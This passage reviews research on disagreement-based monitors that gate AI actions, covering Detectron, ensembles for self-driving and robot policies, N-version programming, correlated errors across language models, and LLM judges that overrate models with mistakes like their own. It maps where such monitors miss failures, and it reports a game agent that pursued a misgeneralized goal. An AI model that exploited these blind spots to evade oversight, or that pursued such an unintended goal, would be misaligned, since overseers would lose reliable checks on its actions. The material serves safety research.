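The heart comparison is not quite fair, because Detectron used decision trees there and the ensembles used small neural networks. On tissue slides, ordinary disagreement detected the shift in only 13% of batches of 50, not far above the 5% expected by chance, although the shift clearly lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues also found agreement misleading on tissue images from another hospital. Networks trained in the ordinary way can agree on an answer that their training data don't determine, and rewarding disagreement exposes such answers.

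"Harmful" has a narrow meaning in this work. A shift counts as harmful if it makes the model less accurate, which is error and not danger. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 slides at each of three hospitals:

| | Healthy slides flagged | Tumours missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original hospital** | 45 | 5 | 95% |
| **Hospital A** | 5 | 45 | 95% |
| **Hospital B** | 88 | 2 | 91% |

By this definition, only the move to Hospital B is harmful, because accuracy falls only there. But patients are in more danger at Hospital A, where the classifier misses nine times as many tumours as at the original hospital. If Detectron raised an alarm at Hospital A, a researcher using this definition would have to count it as false.

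The method also assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that no other kind of shift can be identified without labels. The deletion of Grigorev's database doesn't fit that assumption, because swapping the record changed what the same command did.

### Alarms about harmless changes

All three shifts in those experiments lowered accuracy, and the comparison batches had no shift. The results therefore show that Detectron can distinguish a harmful change from no change, but not how it responds to a harmless change.

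Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, argue that Detectron can raise a false alarm. In their example, the deployed classifier has perfectly learned the boundary between two groups of points. The new points lie beyond the training data, and the classifier still labels them all correctly. But another classifier's boundary can match the correct one among the training points and diverge from it beyond them. That classifier agrees with the deployed one on the old data and disagrees with it on the new, so Detectron raises an alarm although accuracy hasn't changed.

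The example shows that Detectron measures whether the training data determine the answers on the new inputs. If they don't, the deployed model may have got those answers wrong, or it may have extrapolated correctly. A test that uses no labels from the new data can't always distinguish these cases.

Amoukou and colleagues also tested Detectron on data from a US health survey, with many artificial shifts, some harmful and some not. On the largest batches it detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but only 40% of its alarms were correct, which may be no better than chance. About 41% of the artificial shifts across the paper's main experiments were harmful. If the share was similar in this test, a detector that raised an alarm for every batch would also have been correct about 41% of the time.

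However, Detectron may not have been working as intended in that test. When there was no shift, it raised false alarms on 66% of batches of 100 and 88% of batches of 1,000, although its threshold should have kept the rate near 5%. Something in the setup had apparently disrupted the comparison with familiar data. The drawing is therefore better evidence for the objection than the test results are.

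Their alternative predicts errors directly instead of measuring disagreement. A second model learns from labelled examples to predict how large the first model's errors will be. The researchers then choose a cut-off on its predictions that separates large errors from small ones, with at most 20% of the flagged examples wrongly flagged. In use, the software tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off. It raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of that share exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the original share. The statistics account for checking after every input, so frequent checks don't add false alarms.

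The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by the first model's error, so it doesn't have to be accurate. In most of the experiments it explained less than 30% of the variation in those errors. Even so, the method detected 74% of the harmful shifts in the largest batches of survey data, and 96% of its alarms were correct. In a test with natural shifts, the researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from each US state and applied them to other states and later years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in that test, but 98% of its alarms were correct.

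Its guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs the second model wrongly flags does not grow after the shift. This held in about half of the experiments, and the violations elsewhere were small, often below one percentage point. A more serious limit is that the second model can learn only those weaknesses of the first model that appear in its labelled examples. In one experiment, the first model was poor at classifying photographs of blond men, and the shift made such photographs more common. The second model could learn to flag them only because some were already in the labelled data.

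### A flaw in the training objective

Detectron has another weakness, which makes it miss shifts. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, from December 2025, proves that Detectron's training objective can fail to find the largest possible disagreement when there are more than two labels. Rosenfeld and Garg's objective has a similar flaw.

Training a network requires a smooth objective, and a count of disagreements isn't smooth. Detectron instead uses a substitute that rewards the new classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all the labels that the deployed classifier did not choose. With more than two labels, this can make the new classifier agree when it should disagree. Suppose there are five labels and, for some type of input, the old data give a weight of 3 to keeping the deployed classifier's label, while the new data give a weight of 5 to changing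 it. The new classifier should disagree, but the substitute objective is optimised by putting a probability of 3/8, or 37.5%, on the original label and dividing the remaining 62.5% equally among the other four. Each of those gets about 16%, so the original label is still the most probable and the new classifier agrees. With only two labels, the whole 62.5% goes to the other one, so the new classifier disagrees.

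The paper's replacement penalises only the probability left on the deployed classifier's label, so all the remaining probability can go to one other label. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, it raised the AUROC for shift detection from 0.82 to 0.91 with samples of ten patients. With 50 patients, both versions were nearly perfect. But the replacement does not address harmless shifts, because a classifier that is better at disagreeing with the deployed one may also disagree more where the deployed one is right.

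Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, restrict which classifiers can be compared with the deployed one. They train a generator on the saved weights of many normally trained networks to produce weights for new ones. They then adjust the generator until its networks match the original labels on old data and disagree with the deployed classifier on new data. The adjusted generator stays within the range of weights it could already produce, which should exclude many contrived disagreements like the bent boundary.

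When Saragih and colleagues tested a small network on the new CIFAR-10 images, their method's disagreement rate had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, while Detectron got 0.48 to 0.67. The error margins suggest only ten to fifteen runs per result, so the exact figures are uncertain. Detectron also did far worse on tissue slides in these tests than in its original study, so its success seems to depend heavily on the network and the training settings. Both shifts tested were ones that Ginsberg and colleagues had already classed as harmful, so the results don't show whether Saragih and colleagues' restriction prevents alarms about harmless shifts.

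### From a batch to a single action

All these methods raise an alarm about a collection of inputs, but a gate has to allow or stop a single action before it happens. With a single input, Detectron's disagreement rate can only be 0% or 100%. At its usual threshold, it could then raise an alarm only if the new classifiers disagreed on fewer than 5% of familiar inputs tested one at a time. Detectron would also have to train new classifiers for every action. Amoukou and colleagues consider this impractical for a stream of data even with ordinary classifiers, and it would take far more compute with large language models.

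Some evidence suggests that forced disagreement can help identify errors on individual inputs. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, the deployed model became more accurate on the remaining images, so the classifiers tended to disagree first on images it had got wrong. This happened with both familiar and shifted images, so disagreement was related to error within each group. Ginsberg and colleagues did not measure how serious the errors were.

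The error-predicting method processes inputs one at a time but raises an alarm only after many of them. In the census test, the shift began at person 3,300 and the alarm came, on average, at person 3,727. An agent that took one action per person would, on average, have taken more than 400 actions under the new conditions before the alarm. The method's predictions for single inputs are more useful for a gate. They flagged between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors, depending on the quality of the second model, and usually fewer than a quarter of the flags were wrong.

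## Does disagreement predict failures of robots and self-driving cars?

Robots and cars allow a more direct test than image collections do, because observers can see whether a car stays on the road or a robot completes its task. Not every failure is dangerous. A car that leaves the road can kill someone, while a robot arm that misses a sweet only wastes time. The published results conflict, partly because the studies differ in which runs they count as safe.

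### Lane keeping in a simulator

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) report the most favourable results in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They tested whether the spread of an ensemble's steering angles predicts that a simulated car will leave the road. They trained copies of DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA steering network, on more than 32,000 images of a human driving in sunshine, then ran the copies on recordings of earlier simulated drives, which contain 265 failures. Some of these drives took place in darkness or severe weather, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with a deliberately faulty network steering.

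The researchers set the alarm threshold using ordinary sunny drives. They took the highest disagreement in each short window of driving, fitted a curve to these values, and chose a threshold that only about one ordinary window in a thousand should exceed.

They compared the ensembles with two existing detectors. SelfOracle learns to compress and reconstruct familiar camera images, and raises an alarm when a reconstruction is poor. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show how much each part of the image influences the steering. Each cell below gives precision and then recall, in per cent:

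| Drives | Seconds before failure | 5 networks | 10 networks | 50 networks | SelfOracle (reconstruction) | ThirdEye (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 1 | 42 / 100 | 42 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 19 / 93 |
| | 2 | 42 / 100 | 42 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 73 / 96 | 19 / 95 |
| | 3 | 43 / 100 | 43 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 89 | 19 / 93 |
| Moderate weather | 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 51 / 98 | 13 / 87 |
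| | 2 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 47 / 91 | 11 / 75 |
| | 3 | 72 / 70 | 89 / 79 | 72 / 70 | 33 / 62 | 10 / 62 |
| Sunshine, faulty network | 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 77 / 82 | 44 / 99 |
| | 2 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 97 | 61 / 49 | 44 / 97 |
| | 3 | 100 / 81 | 100 / 87 | 94 / 81 | 56 / 41 | 41 / 91 |

The ensemble of ten caught 97% of the failures two seconds before a faulty network steered the car off the road, with no false alarms. At the car's speed of 30 miles per hour, that is about 27 metres of warning. In extreme weather, the ensembles of five and ten caught every failure, but more than half of their alarms were false, and a smaller share of image reconstruction's alarms were false. The five-network ensemble needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image, so computation is not an obstacle for networks this small.

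These are best-case figures, because Grewal and colleagues tried 13 ensemble sizes and five thresholds, then reported the three best sizes, each at its best threshold. They cite earlier work in the same simulator which found that three seconds' warning was enough to prevent a failure at this speed. The ensembles did worst when predicting three seconds ahead, with recall of only 70% to 79% in moderate weather.

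### Which drives counted as safe?

The value of the precision figures depends on how Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the description of the method, false alarms come only from ordinary sunny drives steered by a sound network. If so, the weather tests contain no strange but safe drives, such as a snowy lap that the car completed, and a detector that raised an alarm whenever it snowed would get perfect precision and recall on the snowy drives.

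But a later passage describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions, which would mean safe stretches of the bad-weather drives counted too. The 42% precision of the smaller ensembles fits this reading better, since a threshold set for one false alarm in a thousand ordinary windows should seldom cause one in sunshine. If this reading is right, the 50-network ensemble's perfect scores in extreme weather are strong evidence that disagreement can separate dangerous stretches of a storm from safe ones; otherwise, they show only that storms differ from sunshine. The ensembles' recall in extreme weather did not fall between one and three seconds before a failure, which is what one would expect if the weather kept disagreement high throughout the drive.

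The sunny drives with faulty networks avoid this problem, because the weather was the same in the safe and the failing drives. However, the ensemble wasn't steering. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without leaving the track, and ran these sound networks on images recorded while a faulty one steered. Disagreement in the ensemble therefore shows that the car has reached a position where sound networks differ about how to steer. It can't show that the sound networks are about to make a mistake themselves. When a car drifts towards the edge, its camera records the road from angles that are rare in the training data, although the data did include some examples of recovering from a bad position.

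The image reconstruction results suggest that such drift matters, because that detector responds only to how unfamiliar an image looks. On the sunny drives with faulty networks, it caught 41% of failures three seconds ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 82% one second ahead, so the images apparently became less familiar as the car approached the edge.

The ensembles caught 81% to 87% of these failures three seconds ahead, with far fewer false alarms. Disagreement may have been a more sensitive measure of the same drift, or it may have provided information about risk beyond what familiarity provides. To tell which, researchers would need to include sunny drives on which the car drifted and then recovered, and count them as safe. An alarm that only detects drift would still be useful in a car, since cars often drift before leaving the road, but it would be less useful where nothing looks unusual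 before the damage occurs.

### A second opinion on Tesla's Autopilot

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) compared two systems on real roads. Tesla's Autopilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, steered the car. The second system was a neural network trained on about 100,000 video frames selected from 420 hours of Autopilot driving. Software compared the two steering angles 30 times a second and added up the differences over one second. At the best threshold, it raised an alarm when the angles differed by more than about 3.3 degrees on average.

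The researchers wanted to predict disengagements, when the driver or Autopilot itself ended the automatic steering, and their data contained 6,500 of them. They sampled equal numbers of one-second windows from periods around a disengagement, from five seconds before it to one second after, and from all other driving. At the best threshold, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 9.6%. The paper's headline figure of 90.4% is 100% minus this average. It is the accuracy on a balanced sample, although the abstract presents it as the share of disengagements that the system predicted.

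Ordinary driving is far from balanced. If all 6,500 disengagements come from the 420 hours, the six-second periods around them add up to about 11 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 9.6%, the system would correctly flag about 10 of those 11 hours and wrongly flag about 39 hours of other driving. Only one flagged second in five would be near a disengagement, and the driver would get more than five minutes of false alarms in every hour.

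It is also unknown how many of the disengagements prevented a collision. Drivers may take over because the lane markings are poor, but also because they feel uneasy or want to take an exit. According to the abstract, human annotators had labelled the disengagements as challenging, whereas the body of the paper treats all 6,500 as challenging. Dangerous moments count as safe if nobody took over. Windows from the second after a takeover may also contain the driver's steering, which can differ from the network's even if Autopilot made no mistake.

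Fridman and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet photographs. This test says less about danger but separates disagreement from novelty better, since the test photographs come from the same collection as the training data. Two networks of different designs gave different labels to 23.3% of the 50,000 photographs. The researchers assumed that a human would label all of these correctly:

| What the human checks | Error rate |
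|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.2% |
| 23.3% of the photographs, chosen at random | 19.3% |
| The 23.3% on which the networks disagree | 10.7% |

Disagreement was therefore highly informative about error on familiar images. Both networks gave the same wrong label to the remaining 10.7%. When the networks agreed, they were wrong about 14% of the time.

### Robot copies that fail together

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, found that disagreement within an ensemble of robot policies gave almost no warning of failure. A policy is a model that turns what the robot senses into movements. Theirs learned from 45 demonstrations to pick a particular sweet from a cluttered table. To make it fail, they moved the objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and added noise. They trained a deep ensemble of five copies and used the variance of the copies' actions as a warning score.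 Over 480 attempts, containing 59,779 individual moments, this score had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than chance.

Detectors trained on labelled examples did far better on the same data. An ordinary classifier trained on moments labelled safe or unsafe had an AUROC of 0.987, and TAIL-Safe, the detector that Ahmed and Begum propose, had 0.999.

Ahmed and Begum say the ensemble fails because its copies tend to agree on the same wrong action, a shared error that variance can't reveal. But an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove this explanation, because the score would be just as low if the copies disagreed as often in successful attempts as in failed ones. That could happen if several grasps work and the copies prefer different ones.

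The near-perfect scores of the trained detectors need more caution, because TAIL-Safe's labels may favour TAIL-Safe itself. The method measures whether the camera can see the object, how familiar the view is, and how well the gripper is placed. A small network, trained on which attempts succeeded, combines these measurements into a safety score. A second network learns to predict the lowest value the safety score will reach during the rest of the attempt, so its training labels come from the method's own score as well as from the final outcome.

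All the detectors in the comparison were scored against the same labels. If those labels also came from the safety score, the test partly graded TAIL-Safe against its own formula. Two results suggest that they did. The safety score alone, with no prediction of the future, also had an AUROC of 0.999. In another set of 270 attempts, 56% succeeded but only 30% of the moments counted as safe, so a moment's label was probably not just the outcome of its attempt. The paper also doesn't state that the detectors trained on attempts other than the 480 in the comparison.

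This objection applies less to the ensemble's result, because its AUROC was also 0.525 for whole attempts, where the natural label is whether the robot completed the task. But the comparison was unequal in another way, because the trained detectors had learned from many failures and the ensemble had seen only successful demonstrations. The comparison also covered only one task.

Other studies suggest that near-perfect scores don't carry over easily to new settings. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on one group of simulated tasks, but the best detector on a real robot had an AUROC of 0.84. The real robot made few attempts, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.

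*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a policy's internal features, using attempts labelled as successes or failures. On tasks outside the training data, this detector beat the best alternative by only 4% to 5% on average in simulation. On some of these benchmarks, the best detector compared several actions sampled from the same policy. So when a task has no labelled failures, disagreement can still compete with a trained detector.

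### Why the results conflict

The choice of safe cases may explain much of the difference between the results of the driving study and TAIL-Safe. In TAIL-Safe, the successes and failures apparently both come from scenes that Ahmed and Begum had disturbed, so a detector that responds only to novelty would have trouble telling them apart. In the driving study, many failures happened in storms or after the car had drifted, while the safe cases may have been laps driven in sunshine by a sound network, which a novelty detector would separate well. Both results are therefore roughly what we would expect if disagreement mostly tracks novelty.

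But the studies also differ in other ways. An empty road usually has one good steering angle, whereas a robot can often grasp an object in several ways. The driving ensembles also independently monitored another network's driving, while Ahmed and Begum's copies were trained with the same recipe as the policy that failed. If the recipe had a flaw, all five copies could share it.

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a robot policy 500 times in simulated scenes that all contained an unfamiliar extra mug, and it failed 51 times. The robot always acted on the ordinary instruction, but at each planning step the software also calculated what the robot would have done if the researchers had reworded the instruction, altered the camera image or added noise inside the network. This measures disagreement within one policy, not across a deep ensemble,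 but it tests whether disagreement predicts failure when every scene has the same novel feature.

Over the first five planning steps, disagreement caused by rewording the instructions predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.60. For altered images and internal noise, the AUROC was 0.51. An alarm based on rewording that caught 80% of the failures would also have gone off in 67.5% of the successful attempts. Altering the images caused about four times as much disagreement as rewording the instructions, but that disagreement predicted failure less well, so the size of the disagreement is a poor guide to its value as a warning.

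Li, Tan and colleagues looked only at the first few steps because failed attempts last longer. A successful attempt ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed one continues until time runs out. The number of planning steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.999, but that number is known only after the attempt ends. A warning score that adds up over time, or keeps its highest value, can therefore get a high AUROC without giving any early warning.

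Disagreement became more informative later in the attempts. By about the twelfth planning step, disagreement under internal noise had an AUROC of at least 0.70 among the attempts still running. As with the drifting car, the robot may already have been in trouble by then. The late figures are uncertain because only 85 to 175 attempts remained, and many of the successes among them were unusually slow.

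### Allowing for several good actions

Many recent robot policies are generative, so they can produce different actions from the same camera image. When several actions are good, as with the box that a car can pass on either side, the policy's actions can have high variance even though nothing is wrong.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) replaces variance with entropy, calculated from many actions sampled from one policy. Entropy stays fairly low when the samples form a few tight clusters, even if they are far apart, and rises when the samples scatter without clustering. The method combines entropy with a novelty detector trained on successful attempts, and raises an alarm only if both scores are high.

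They tested this on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel. They sorted the attempts into the four groups that a fair test of a gate needs: familiar successes, unfamiliar successes, familiar failures and unfamiliar failures. On average, both the entropy and the novelty score were clearly higher in familiar failures than in unfamiliar successes. This is evidence that disagreement among samples can carry information about failure beyond the novelty of the scene.

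Whole attempts were harder to classify:

| Detector | Average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Older novelty detector based on clusters of familiar images | 61% |
| New novelty detector alone | 67% |
| Action entropy alone | 74% |
| Alarm only if entropy and the new novelty score are both high | 78% |

The older novelty detector raised a false alarm in 76% of the successful attempts. The combined alarm caught 91% of the failures but went off in 35% of the successes. Failed attempts often last longer, which gives a detector more chances to cross its threshold and may have helped all of these methods.

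The test did not include a deep ensemble. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, do use a small ensemble, with a measure of disagreement designed for generative policies. These policies use flow matching: they start from random numbers and move them in small steps until they form an action. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of the next move. The researchers compare the velocities of different networks at the same intermediate points. For two ideal models, they prove that

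KL divergence = ∫₀¹ *s*/(1 − *s*) × (average of ‖*u*₁ − *u*₂‖²) d*s*

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two models' velocities, and *s* runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (a finished action). The average is over the points the first model passes through. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The score therefore compares the full range of actions each model could produce.

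Suppose two models each pass a box on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If a gate samples one action from each, the actions will differ in half of the cases. But the models' distributions are identical, so their velocities are too, and the new score is zero. If one model always goes left and the other always goes right, the score is high, although both routes may be safe.

In simulated and real-world experiments, this method detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. So an ensemble can help detect robot failures, and TAIL-Safe's poor result for the variance of actions doesn't rule out other ways of measuring disagreement. But the new score is also zero if all the networks have learned the same wrong behaviour, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often the alarm goes off in unfamiliar but safe situations.

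Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by estimating disagreement from a single trained policy. They calculate how much the weights in its last layer could vary while still fitting the training data, and how much the robot's action would vary as a result. Each possible version of the network keeps the same weights from the first step to the last. An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the effects of differences in these weights as independent from step to step, so in its estimate they largely cancel out.

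In a small test with 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate was 1/46 of the variance among 4,000 sampled versions of the network, while the new method's estimate was within 1% of that variance. BayesDiff's estimate also halved whenever the number of steps doubled. Engineers use more steps to calculate a robot's actions more accurately. If they did so and kept the same alarm threshold, a gate based on BayesDiff would raise fewer alarms even though the policy itself had not changed.

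## When do all the models agree and all go wrong?

A disagreement gate lets an action through when every model gives the same answer, so it misses any error that all the models share. The ambiguity decomposition implies that comparing outputs can't reveal such errors. Shared errors may explain why the five robot copies in the TAIL-Safe experiments gave almost no warning of failure. How common these errors are depends on what the models have in common, such as training data or the work of other models that they read.

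### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter selects the majority output. The method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions written separately from one specification and found that different versions often contained similar mistakes. The University of Washington's *Probably not*, a summary for students, concludes that extra versions may add to reliability but don't multiply it.

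Suppose three versions each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, all three fail on one input in a million. But if 0.3% of inputs are so hard that all three fail on them, joint failures are about 3,000 times as common, even though each version's failure rate is still 1%.

When the stakes are very high, testing the finished system can't show whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates aircraft software needs, because joint failures at those rates are too rare to measure.

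Cost also limited the method's use, since writing five versions takes about five times as much work as writing one. Language models now write programs so cheaply that people are trying the method again, as Shape of Code reports. But if one model or five similar models write all five versions, we have less reason to expect independent mistakes than we did with separate human programmers.

### Two methods trained on the same data

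*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured shared error in a system that labels records of network traffic as Normal, Low, Medium or High, according to how serious a possible attack is. Two models label each record. A random forest combines the votes of 500 decision trees, while a nearest-neighbour model uses the labels of the five most similar training records. The two methods work very differently, but both learned from the same 175,341 records and use the same 30 features of each record.

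The researchers tested them on 82,332 other records:

| | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Random forest wrong | 19.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour model wrong | 19.7% |
| Both wrong, if their errors were independent | 3.8% |
| Both wrong, as observed | 13.4% |

The forest and the nearest-neighbour model were both wrong 3.53 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. When the forest was wrong, the nearest-neighbour model was also wrong about 69% of the time, and in roughly 88% of these joint errors both gave the same wrong label.

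Disagreement still helped predict error. The models disagreed on 13.75% of the records, and the system's final label was wrong for about 64% of those, compared with 14% of the records on which they agreed. But agreement was six times as common as disagreement, so 57.2% of the system's errors came from records where the models agreed.

McDonnell and colleagues also counted under-predictions, where the label is too low. These errors matter most for safety because they can leave an attack unexamined, while a label that is too high wastes an analyst's time. The count reflects danger more closely than a plain error rate does, although it treats a Medium attack labelled Low the same as a High attack labelled Normal. The models agreed on 1,625 of the 1,793 under-predictions (90.6%).

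The 90.6% figure understates how useful disagreement was, because the researchers calculated it after a repair had already removed most of the under-predictions made in disagreement. If the system had simply averaged the two models' probabilities, it would have made about 3,950 under-predictions, including the same 1,625 made in agreement. A gate that sent every disagreement to an analyst would therefore have missed about 41% of these dangerous errors, which is still a serious gap but much smaller than 90.6%.

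### Two repairs and what they miss

The first repair is to use the more severe label whenever the models disagree. Compared with averaging, this removed 92.8% of the under-predictions that occurred when the models disagreed and reduced the overall under-prediction rate from 4.80% of records to 2.18%. The share of exactly correct labels fell from 80.8% to 79.4% because more labels were too high. The rule has no effect when the models agree.

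The second repair deals with some of those cases by sending a record to an analyst when both models label it Normal but their averaged probabilities are uncertain. This rule uses uncertainty, which can be high even when the models agree. It selected 5,590 records, or 6.79% of the total, and would reduce under-predictions to 1.70% if the analyst judged every one correctly. The analyst would find about 395 attacks, or one in every 14 records reviewed.

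According to the paper, the second repair caught every dangerous error among the unanimous all-clears. But the paper also reports 448 such errors, and catching 395 of them would be 88%. In about 1,180 of the 1,625 under-predictions made in agreement, both models labelled an attack Low or Medium when it was more serious. Neither repair applies to these cases, because they were not all-clears.

McDonnell and colleagues describe these remaining errors as a ceiling, since no rule for combining two models can recover an answer that neither gives. But some of these errors were avoidable with the same data and features. CatBoost, another kind of decision-tree model, used the same 30 features and by itself under-predicted on only 2.13% of records, about the same as the two models with the first repair. It also recognised 96% of the High-severity attacks, compared with 74% for the two-model system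 with both repairs. So a better single model was at least as safe here as a pair with a rule for handling disagreement, and adding it to the pair could have exposed many of their shared errors.

The researchers claim more broadly that the problem gets worse as models improve, because better models disagree less. They compared a lighter and a heavier forest on the network records and on hospital records of patients with diabetes. The hospital task was to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, return later or not return at all. An under-prediction meant predicting a better outcome than the patient had.

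| | Network, lighter forest | Network, heavier forest | Hospital, lighter forest | Hospital, heavier forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest's accuracy | 80.27% | 80.74% | 48.32% | 48.72% |
| Disagreement | 15.31% | 13.75% | 45.31% | 44.97% |
| Errors made in agreement | 55.46% | 57.19% | 38.98% | 39.26% |
| Under-predictions, as a share of records | 1.83% | 2.18% | 13.70% | 13.83% |

Every change is in the predicted direction, but small. For the network records, the researchers also cut the number of features from 37 to 30 when they enlarged the forest, so the larger forest may not be the cause. For the hospital records, only the number of trees changed, and the effects were a fraction of a percentage point. The forests' accuracy rose by less than half a point in both cases, so this hardly tests what happens when models become much more capable.

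### Language models from different companies

Language models vary far more in ability, but comparing their errors is harder than it looks. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, and two weak models may agree much less often while sharing more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by calculating how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree:

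similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Here are two invented pairs answering questions with four options:

| Accuracy of each model | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 85% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 0.40 |

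The models in the second pair agree less often but are more alike. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as opposites just because their top answers differ.

They applied the measure to 130 models and two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. To keep closely related models from distorting the results, they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, because mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as agents.

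Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, handle accuracy more simply. They look only at questions that both models got wrong, and count how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Correct answers can't inflate this figure. They used the answers of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and of 349 models on one run by the company Hugging Face. Their regression gives these estimates:

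| Agreement when both models are wrong | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| If they chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 60% | 40% |
| The same, but each one standard deviation more accurate | 74% | 45% |
| Two models of average accuracy from the same company | 62% | 46% |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer to how often two models gave the same wrong answer, while on Hugging Face the two mattered about equally. Using models from different companies therefore helps less than a gate's designer might hope. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

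These figures may overstate the danger. When two strong models miss the same exam question, the cause may be a tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong and both models right. An agent that writes commands also has many more ways to be wrong than a model choosing among four options, so two agents may be less likely to make the same mistake. Both studies support the claim that stronger models share more errors, but the exact rates probably don't apply to agents.

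Similarity also affects gates in which one model reviews another's proposed action. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

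### A correlation that proves less than it seems to

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even closer relationship for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

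Unlike the other two measures, this one does not correct for accuracy. A more basic problem is that it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, which makes their errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Imagine two people who independently pick random percentages between 0 and 100 as the chance of heads in each of a series of coin tosses. Both forecasts are too low whenever a coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. The correlation between their errors is 0.75, almost the same as for the three models. Spiro contrasts his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be comparable.

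Other results in the study are better evidence of shared error. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias, and we could not detect it from how much the models disagreed. Human forecasters on Metaculus did much better on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The models' errors were therefore not all due to unpredictable events. But the humans could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only its title and background.

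### When the danger is missing from the model's view

Models can also share an error because none of them has learned to detect what matters. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, give an example with a single agent, which they trained to play the simple video game CoinRun on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

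At each step, the agent could ask for help, in which case a second agent trained on the new levels would choose the next move. The researchers tried five rules for when to ask, all based on how uncertain the agent was about its next move. All five improved its results. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked clearly better, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to be useful.

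The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a type of novelty detector, on the screen image and, separately, on the agent's internal state. It did better than the agent's own uncertainty but only about as well as random requests, and its requests had no visible connection to the coin.

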